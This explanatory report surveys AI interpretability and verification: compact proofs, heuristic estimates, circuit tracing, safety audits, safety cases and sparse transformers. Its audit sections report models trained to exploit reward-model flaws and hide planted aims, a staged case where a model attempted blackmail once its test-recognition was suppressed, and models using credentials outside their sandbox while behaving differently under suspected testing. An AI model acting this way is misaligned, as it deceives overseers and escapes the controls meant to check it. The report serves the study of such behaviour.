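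The proof's first shortcut uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. It replaces an input such as 50, 12, 31, 20 with simpler inputs that contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), such as 50, 12, 12, 20 and 50, 31, 31, 20. If the network gets all the simpler inputs right, it also gets the original right, because a mixture of 12s and 31s can't distort the output more than the worse of the two does alone. The proof also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers. The number of cases left to check grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64), and adding more numbers to the input adds little work.

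This cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent across the 151 networks. It leaves about 790,000 inputs without a guarantee, although a typical network gets only about 13,000 wrong. For new networks that found the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, it guaranteed accuracies of at least 94.1, 91.4 and 88.4 per cent respectively, in under two minutes.

The other 100 of the researchers' 102 proof strategies are variants of a still shorter proof. This proof groups together all numbers well below the largest and assumes that the one that would do the most damage is present. It also finds the worst case for several parts of the network separately.

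| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Faster than cubic, best version | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| With the cheapest checks of attention and the direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |

Taking the worst case of each part separately loses accuracy because those worst cases may be impossible to combine, which is also why the courier's checker rejected a good model. Suppose two parts of a network add to the score of the right answer, and both depend on the largest number in the input. If that number is 10, the first part adds 0 and the second adds 8. If it is 40, the first adds 8 and the second adds 0. The total is always 8, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0.

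The averaging trick fixes much of this. For each possible largest number, the researchers calculate the average amount the second part adds and move it into the calculation for the first part. In the example, the first calculation then gives 8 in both cases, nothing is left over in the second, and the minimum is 8. On the real networks, the trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy. The researchers knew where to use it only because they knew which parts of the network depended strongly on which numbers.

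The checks in the last row of the table that need the least computation hardly reduce the total, because the researchers found no way to check the copying step with as little computation. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the networks' weights do the copying.

### Small errors at their worst

The attention step depends on a 64-by-64 table that holds a score for every pairing of the last number with a number under consideration. All the rows are almost the same, and the scores rise steadily from left to right, so a single pattern describes nearly the whole table. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Among proofs of the same length that relied on the pattern, guarantees tended to be better for networks that followed it more closely.

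Nobody can explain the small remainder. It looks like random noise, so Gross and colleagues call errors of this kind structureless. A proof has to account for them, because they might all shift the answer in the same wrong direction.

Suppose 10,000 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.01. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the total is typically about 1. In the worst case they all have the same sign and the total is 100. Adding up the actual terms gives the real total, but this takes 10,000 steps, which is the work a short proof is supposed to avoid.

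The errors also build up from one step to the next. The attention table is the product of four smaller tables of weights. Multiplying them out in full takes many operations, so the researchers tried keeping only the main pattern of each and putting a worst-case limit on the rest. Each remainder was small, but the limit on their combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. In a network with dozens of layers, the errors would have many more steps over which to build up in the proof, even if they cancel out in practice.

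### Networks that combine rearrangements

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to settle a disagreement between two earlier groups, which had reverse-engineered the same kind of network and published different explanations of how it works. The networks receive two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

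Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed. In the most common case, a network represents the five objects as five evenly spaced points, and each rearrangement swaps the points around. To test this explanation, they wrote a program that builds an ideal network that follows it exactly. Because of the symmetry, the ideal network's score for the right answer beats the runner-up by the same margin on every input, so a single run finds the margin. The program then calculates the most the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must also be right.

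The researchers trained 100 networks. For 45 of them, the proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy in about a third of the time brute force took. For about half, it guaranteed nothing. Many of these failures were informative, because inspecting the networks showed that the explanation didn't fit them. Among the 55 networks without a visible mismatch, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent.

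A proof based on one of the earlier explanations, which relied on a different symmetry, guaranteed nothing for any network. Supporters of that explanation had tested it by changing parts of a network and watching the effect. Wu and colleagues ran the same tests on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results still supported it. A good guarantee is therefore strong evidence that people understand a network, while a guarantee of zero is weaker evidence that they don't, since the proof may have been too pessimistic.

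### Larger models and automated provers

Both studies used tiny networks on tasks with exact answers. Researchers had to write each proof strategy by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) names as the main obstacle to compact proofs for larger models. A crosscoder is a second, simpler network that describes the activations in all of a model's layers at once. It uses a large set of "features", only a few of which are active for any input. Ideally, each feature stands for a recognisable concept.

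Gross explained to Filan how a crosscoder could supply most of a proof automatically. A program would first calculate how accurate the model would be if the crosscoder's description were perfect. It would then bound how far the description is from the real activations and how much that error could change the output. It would also need to bound the combined effect of several features being active together, because their effects may not simply add up.

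In the 2026 work, crosscoders trained with an added penalty kept a significant share of the model's performance when the researchers used only the strongest feature for each neuron and input. If one feature dominates each neuron, a proof has less interaction to bound. But this is an experimental result rather than a guarantee, and nobody appears to have published a useful compact proof for a language model in commercial use.

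Gross told Filan that he began the project because he wanted proofs about networks. It became mainly a way to grade explanations, since proofs turned out to be very hard to find. He still had not met any obstacle that seemed fundamental, and he argued that proofs would be a good target for automated systems. When an AI model labels another model's neurons, it's hard to know how far to trust the labels, whereas people can check a proof without trusting the system that wrote it. They can then judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how much it guarantees.

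A compact proof only has to be quick to check, and the time spent finding it does not count towards its length. So a system that spent months searching for a proof could still produce a useful one. This is realistic, given that an AI programming tool has already written most of a leading network verifier.

But an automated prover can only find a short proof if one exists, and there may not be one for structureless errors. Gross gave the example of random directions in a space with many dimensions. Almost any two of them are nearly at right angles, which keeps a network's features from interfering with each other. To prove that 10,000 particular directions are nearly at right angles to each other, a program has to check about 50 million pairs. Gross said a much faster method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

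He therefore proposed that developers change the network by training it further to remove noise that does nothing, and by replacing helpful randomness with a regular arrangement that is easier to check. Proofs about small networks would probably take much less work with automated provers. For large networks, more depends on whether developers can remove the noise without making the model worse. Certified training makes models somewhat worse by lowering their accuracy.

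### Giving up proof for estimates

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the Max-of-K project, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from it. It considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal because a proof has to account for every possible interaction between parts of the network, including accidental ones. Ruling out hidden patterns is hard throughout mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians expect it.

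The Center's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which gives a best estimate by assuming there is no pattern except where someone has pointed one out. For π, it treats the digits as random and estimates that one in ten is a zero. If someone later found a pattern in the digits, the estimate would change, whereas a correct proof would still hold. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at the Center, drafted a heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K networks that estimated the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' minimums, but unlike those minimums, they could have been too high.

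The Center proposes surprise accounting to judge how good such an explanation is. It measures surprise in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten in a row carry 10. The total is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the details in the explanation that could have been different, and it rises as the explanation gets longer. The second term falls as the explanation accounts for more of what happened.

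The Center's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs, made of AND, OR and NOT gates, that always outputs "true". Its top and bottom halves use the same inputs and meet at a final gate. There are 256 possible inputs, so without any explanation the result is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
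|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three of its four possible inputs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR removes more than half of the surprise. Noticing the NOT gates seems to add almost nothing by itself. But together with the way the AND and OR gates match, the NOT gates show that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be true, so the output is always "true". Here the best explanation is also a proof, but the Center doesn't expect that in general.

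Researchers could run a real model on many samples and find, for example, that it misbehaves less than once in a million. They would then look for the explanation that has the lowest total surprise given this result, and use it to estimate how often the model misbehaves in cases they had not sampled.

Estimates that treat part of a network as random risk missing a pattern. A developer who had planted a hidden flaw would want the rest of the network to look random, and such an estimate would overstate the network's safety. The Center expects it will need to search for explanations while a model is training, partly to catch such flaws.

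### Better than sampling, on random networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set the more concrete goal of learning about a network's outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. The Center believes this is possible wherever sampling works. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, the speaker's team conjectures that some method based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. The team had already found that methods with white-box access estimate the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling, and then moved to simpler networks with random weights.

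For example, suppose one unit computes 0.6 × *a* + 0.8 × *b*, where *a* and *b* are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its output has the same distribution, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the chance that it exceeds 4.5 is about 3 in a million. We can calculate this from the two weights, but someone who tried 5,000 random inputs would almost certainly never see an output that large.

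In later layers the distributions are no longer exactly normal, because the ReLU units bend them. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, wrote programs that carry a summary of the distribution from layer to layer. The summary starts with the averages and how pairs of units vary together, and can include corrections for how far the values depart from the normal distribution. (MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are plain networks of the kind used in ACAS Xu. Wilson Wu, one of the lead researchers, also led the study of rearrangement networks.)

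The tests used networks with 256 units in each layer. For networks with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was about 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method provably beats sampling for any fixed number of layers if the layers are wide enough. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, but the current programs spend most of their running time on other steps.

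The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers chose a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, which is too few to give useful estimates for events rarer than about one in 5,700. For events 100 times rarer than that, the method's typical error was still under 30 per cent, and it beat the other methods they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

This matters for safety because ordinary training works from samples, so it does not select against a dangerous output too rare to appear in them. A developer with a good estimate of the output's probability could train the network to reduce that estimate without ever seeing the output. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to do this for catastrophes, by training a model until their estimated frequency is acceptably low. The plan needs an estimator that stays reliable even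 when the network works against it. It also needs a mathematically defined score for how good or bad each output is, so the problem of writing a specification remains. In *returning to arc*, the Center's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

The 2026 results apply to untrained networks with random weights, and to inputs drawn from a distribution with a known formula, which text written by people does not have. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random network with 16, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as training made the weights less random. For trained networks, they expect to need a record of how training changed the weights, to separate the patterns it created from what is still random.

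## Frontier language models: what reading their internals has shown in safety audits

Researchers have no compact proofs for the models behind commercial chatbots, so those who study these models aim for partial descriptions. They look for signs of particular concepts in a model's activity and trace how these affect its answers. AI companies now use the results in safety audits, which check for unwanted behaviour that a model doesn't show in ordinary use.

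### Finding features

Most neurons serve several functions, so researchers look instead for features, which are patterns across many neurons that ideally match one concept each. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, which works like a crosscoder on a single layer. It learns to rebuild the layer's activations accurately from only a few patterns in a large dictionary.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and on some sentence their activations are 3 and 4. The autoencoder's dictionary holds three patterns: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could describe the activations exactly either as 3 of A plus 4 of B or as 5 of C, because 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Training also penalises the total strength of the patterns, which is 7 with A and B but 5 with C, so it favours C. If C is strong on French sentences and weak on others, researchers label it "French".

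Researchers guess a feature's label from examples. The penalty favors short descriptions because researchers want them, but the network might still compute with A and B separately. Researchers therefore have to test whether a feature affects what the model does.

### Tracing one answer

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic connects features to explain a single answer. They train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of blocks of neurons from their inputs. They substitute it for those blocks in the original network and call the result a replacement model.

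For each prompt, the researchers hold the attention weights at the values the real model produced. They also add error nodes, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. Each feature's effect on a later one can then be calculated by multiplication, and the effects can be summed.

Take a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. With invented numbers, the score for "Austin" might break down like this:

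| Source | Strength | Effect per unit | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| "Name a capital" feature | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Error node | – | – | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 |

The researchers next trace the "Texas" feature to the word "Dallas" and keep working back to the prompt. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph. To check it, they change a feature and watch the output. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the real model's Texas features with California ones on a prompt like this, the model answered "Sacramento".

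### How much stays unexplained

The error node in the table accounts for a sixth of the score, and nobody knows what it stands for. If error nodes took the same share at each of three steps back towards the prompt, features would account for (5/6)³, or 58 per cent, of the influence. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the research, reports that the best replacement model for an 18-layer model chose the same next word or word fragment as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. Error nodes hide this gap on any one prompt because they restore the original model's answer without explaining it.

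In 2025 Anthropic's researchers thought their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from that quarter. Anthropic acknowledged this limit when it released the software, writing in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

Because the graph holds attention fixed, it also can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention in terms of features. Changing features and watching the result is a useful but inconclusive check. In the networks that combine rearrangements, such tests supported a wrong explanation.

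Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath, writing on Neuronpedia, a site for sharing interpretability results, compare the work to biology, where mechanisms also emerge without anyone programming them. The comparison is apt because each graph is a detailed observation of one answer to one prompt, but a developer who wants to know what a model will never do needs a claim about all prompts.

### The auditing game

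In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an aim deliberately hidden in a model. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and used invented documents to teach it what the flaws were. One flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, and the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim.

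Three of the four teams found it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the team without access to the training data failed. That team could only converse with the model, while the others could also study its internals.

The game shows that auditors with broad access can uncover a hidden aim. It provides much less evidence about interpretability, because the winning teams could have found the aim by searching the invented documents in the training data, without reading any activations. They also knew that there was something to find. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know whether there is, and if the audit finds nothing, can't tell whether the model has no hidden aim or the audit missed it.

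### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), compared sets of tools. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 language models, then trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator, built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model in 16 runs with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

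| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| A tool that shifts the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

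The three best tools need no access to activations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that read or change internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. These tools made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations.

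Part of the problem was the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes neglected a tool, failed to separate signal from noise, or saw good evidence but drew no conclusion from it. A stronger investigator might learn more from the same activations. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has invested heavily in interpretability, so they had no obvious reason to make the field look weak.

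Even the best tool missed the planted behaviour in 42 per cent of runs. Its advantage was modest on models trained on conversations, and mostly disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confessing. Of the models tested, those with both kinds of training are probably the most similar to a model that hides something well.

### Words a model is close to saying

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for reading activations, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). It lists the words that a given pattern of activity tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. The auditors in AuditBench did not have this method.

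The researchers calculate how a tiny change in each activation would change the score of every word in the model's vocabulary, then average the results over a thousand prompts. Suppose raising one activation increases the score for "fake" at a rate of 3 in each of two texts, but changes the score for "river" at a rate of +6 in one text and −6 in the other. The averages are 3 for "fake" and 0 for "river", so the lens keeps "fake", which the activation promotes in general, and drops "river", whose link to the activation depended on the text.

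Only a few of these word patterns are strongly active at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that such small sets can describe. When asked to count to five and introspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only the count, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted. The model still wrote fluently when the researchers suppressed the J-space, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, described by The Decoder, they altered the J-space while the model worked on a Spanish passage. The model kept writing good Spanish but called the language French and named Victor Hugo as the author instead of Gabriel García Márquez.

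The researchers also tried the lens on two models deliberately given bad aims. For one trained to please biased reward models, the lens output included "reward" and "bias". For one disposed to write malicious code, it included "secretly" and "trick". The results are striking, but the researchers knew in both cases what they had planted.

The most useful result for auditors came from a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail a supervisor. As the model processed the emails, before it wrote anything, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space. When the researchers suppressed those words, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. It had behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested, which nobody could have established from its answers alone.

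Gurnee and colleagues think the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. They do not claim that a language model has the full architecture that the neuroscientific theory of a "global workspace" ascribes to the brain, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. The main limit for an audit is that the J-space holds a small part of a model's activity. Anthropic says it plays no part in most of what a model does, including recalling simple facts, so the lens could miss bad behavior that doesn't depend on the J-space.

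### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to the card, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a pair of language models to describe its activations in words. The first model writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, not for true descriptions, so a description can read well and still mislead. The descriptions revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without saying so. Anthropic also searched activations for signs of deception and strategic manipulation in Claude Mythos Preview and later in Opus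 4.7, by which time the search had become routine.

Safety audits still rely more on behaviour than on internals. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, as the company's most comprehensive alignment test. Opus 5.5 had the best score of any model so far, though Anthropic adds that its testing still has limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, not a measured failure rate. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research but stated that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment.

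The problem with tests has since grown. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, used credentials or files outside its sandbox, the sealed environment it ran in, in 3.1 per cent of more than 1,800 test scenarios, down from 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister version, Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising that it was being tested. One way to check is to suppress the signs of recognition, as in the blackmail scenario, but researchers can suppress only the signs they can locate.

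### Detecting most problems by 2027

In an April 2025 essay quoted in velocityeleven's *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that people outside the field are right to worry that developers do not understand their own AI systems. In the same essay, he set a goal for interpretability to be able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability would not reliably find deception. Current methods leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception cannot rule it out. He thought studying behaviour alone would also be unreliable, and he wanted interpretability to be one safeguard among several.

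His team had already reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a much simpler method, at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total is above a set level. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, and by the end of the year it was choosing narrower problems on which it could measure success and trying the simplest method first.

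As of late 2026, the published evidence is closer to Nanda's view. Even in models with planted behaviours, where researchers know the right answer, interpretability tools have not been the best detectors. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's problems, so nobody can calculate what share a tool detects, which makes Amodei's target hard to check. The best argument for his side is the J-lens, which refines the logit lens, an older tool that did little to help the AuditBench investigator. Repeating that experiment with the J-lens would be a fair test.

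Work on model internals is worth continuing because testing cannot trigger every failure. A model could, for example, misbehave only when its input contains the solution to a problem that nobody can solve, such as the prime factors of a very large number, and no tester could write that input. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses creating the internal activity that such an input would cause and training the model to behave well in response. Developers would have to avoid creating activity that amounts to the model believing that they want the bad action, since it would then learn the wrong lesson.

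The same work recommends keeping some methods out of training so that they remain useful as tests. If training penalises whatever a detector flags, the model may improve, or it may change in ways the detector misses. Gurnee and colleagues' own training experiment could lead to a similar problem. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space. If a developer trained every model this way, finding "honest" there would be less reassuring.

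### Safety cases

Without a guarantee, developers have begun to offer safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe these as organised arguments, able to stand up to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as a way for AI developers to explain why their systems are safe enough. A safety case can include proofs, but it can also rest on tests, monitoring and judgement, so it provides assurance rather than a guarantee.

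OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The first guidelines include tracking whether models recognise tests, with limits that would block a run, and keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that they do not cover the use of finished models.

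By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. It also explained that OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so the company trains frontier models without live internet access and depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. This resembles the aircraft engineer's monitor and backup, but a drone's monitor only has to measure the distance to a boundary, while OpenAI's monitors have to recognise many kinds of harmful behaviour.

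Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case and divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

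That limitation could affect several claims at once. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim at 5 per cent, the chance that tests miss it at 20 per cent, and the chance that monitoring then misses the harmful action at 10 per cent. Multiplying these gives 1 in 1,000. If the models that pass by telling tests from real use also evade monitors, the last figure could be close to 100 per cent and the product about 1 in 100. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs, even though those programs, unlike a model with a hidden aim, could not deliberately evade checks.

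Anthropic updates the argument with each release by describing what has changed. For Mythos 5.2, it judged that the model's greater abilities had weakened some of the support for claims 3 and 4, but that the conclusions had more support than they needed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk was still low, but worried that a developer who dismisses each small change in turn could keep using an argument after it has stopped being credible.

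## Weight-sparse transformers and Steerling-8B: language models trained to be readable

Safety auditors mostly try to read networks that weren't trained to be readable, but some researchers train models to be easier to read. OpenAI has trained small language models in which almost every weight is zero, and the company Guide Labs has trained a larger one whose last step adds up contributions from named concepts. In both cases people can see some of the computation directly and can sometimes use this to predict how the model will fail.

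### Explaining a model or choosing a readable one

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against using black-box models for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner, and then explaining them with a second, simpler model. Unless the simpler model matches the original perfectly, in which case it could replace it, its explanations are wrong in some cases, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Rudin wanted people to use models they can read directly, such as a short list of rules. She also disputed the common belief that such models must be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as a person's age.

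The courier firm could make the mistake she describes. Suppose an analyst can't see the weights of its two-weight model and infers from past outputs that the price is 3 euros per kilometre. This rule fits every record, but it gives 6 euros for the trip through traffic, while the model gives 18. Anyone who could read the weights would see at once that the price is based on time.

Rudin's advice is easiest to follow when a model has a few inputs. Nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that produces fluent text, so researchers who want readable language models settle for making some parts readable. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, sort these attempts into five design principles:

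- Functional transparency means building the model from operations simple enough to inspect, such as one curve per input, with the values of the curves added up.
- Concept alignment means training the model's internal numbers to match concepts that people recognise.
- Representational decomposability means keeping different kinds of information in separate parts of the model's activity, so that people can change one without disturbing the others.
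- Explicit modularisation means dividing the model into modules and adding a router that picks which of them handle each input.
- Latent sparsity induction means training an otherwise ordinary network to use few of its connections or activations, so that small circuits form without anyone laying them out.

Modular designs are already common because running only a few of a model's modules at a time saves computation. But designers usually train the router to spread the work evenly, which doesn't train the modules to specialise in anything a person would recognise. Some newer designs use hundreds of thousands of tiny modules, in the hope that each will handle one feature, and others route text by task or language family. Even then, someone who knows that a sentence went to the module for Romance languages doesn't know what the module did with it.

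The survey counts a design as intrinsically interpretable only if the readable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing them changes the answer. An explanation fitted afterwards, like the analyst's, doesn't qualify. Gao, Meng and colleagues add that researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale and have no agreed way to measure how interpretable a model is.

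### Setting nearly all the weights to zero

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers follow the last of the five principles. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank during training, from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

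Suppose a table has four weights and the procedure keeps the two with the largest absolute values. After one update they are 0.90, −0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, so the last two become 0. Gradient descent still calculates a change for all four at the next update. If the second weight shrinks to −0.03 and the third grows from 0 to 0.04, the third is kept and the second becomes 0. Training therefore determines which connections remain as well as how strong they are.

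Ordinary training can spread one concept over many neurons without penalty. When connections are scarce, spreading a concept uses them up, so training tends to give it a few neurons of its own. Gao and colleagues found that reducing the number of nonzero weights made the models more readable but less capable. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both readability and capability.

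"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" measures readability using 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, it has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on how the string began. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them in different ways.

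They then used pruning to look for the smallest part of the network that could do each task. A node is a neuron, or one of the channels through which the layers pass numbers to each other, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Pruning gives each node a switch and trains the switches to keep the error on the task low with as few nodes on as possible. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training data. The pruned network had to reach an error equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent.

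For the same error, the circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, switching off only the nodes in the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed.

### Closing a string and counting brackets

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The model then writes a double mark if the copied signal is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

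This is as close as anyone has come to reading part of a language model the way a programmer reads code. Reading one circuit took a researcher about a day, and it was one of three that Gao and colleagues chose because they looked simple.

The second circuit closes lists. In Python, a simple list ends with one square bracket, and a list inside a list can end with two. The circuit detects each opening bracket, and an attention head averages this signal over the text so far. A second head signals two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

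An average is a strange way to count, because it depends on the length of the text. With invented numbers, suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Length in tokens | Average | Brackets the model writes | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | Yes |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Yes |
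| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two | No |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | No |

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that a stray bracket in a comment or a long enough list would fool the model, and both did. The long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability, so reading the sparse model revealed a flaw in models that nobody can read. This is a small example of what Soares suggested a science of AI should be able to do, which is to predict a network's odd failures before anyone sees them.

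To show that the model can fail, researchers need only one mechanism and one input that breaks it, but to guarantee that it always closes strings correctly, they would have to account for everything else that could affect the answer. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The bracket counter's six channels have 283 edges, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think the bracket counter would be hard to trace for someone who didn't already know which task to look at.

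### What it costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce this, but they also think that fundamental constraints make sparse models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". So far they have not been able to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and GPT-3 has thousands of times as many.

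They suggest two ways round this. One is to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3 and look for patterns that larger models might share. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. In a first test with four-layer networks, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

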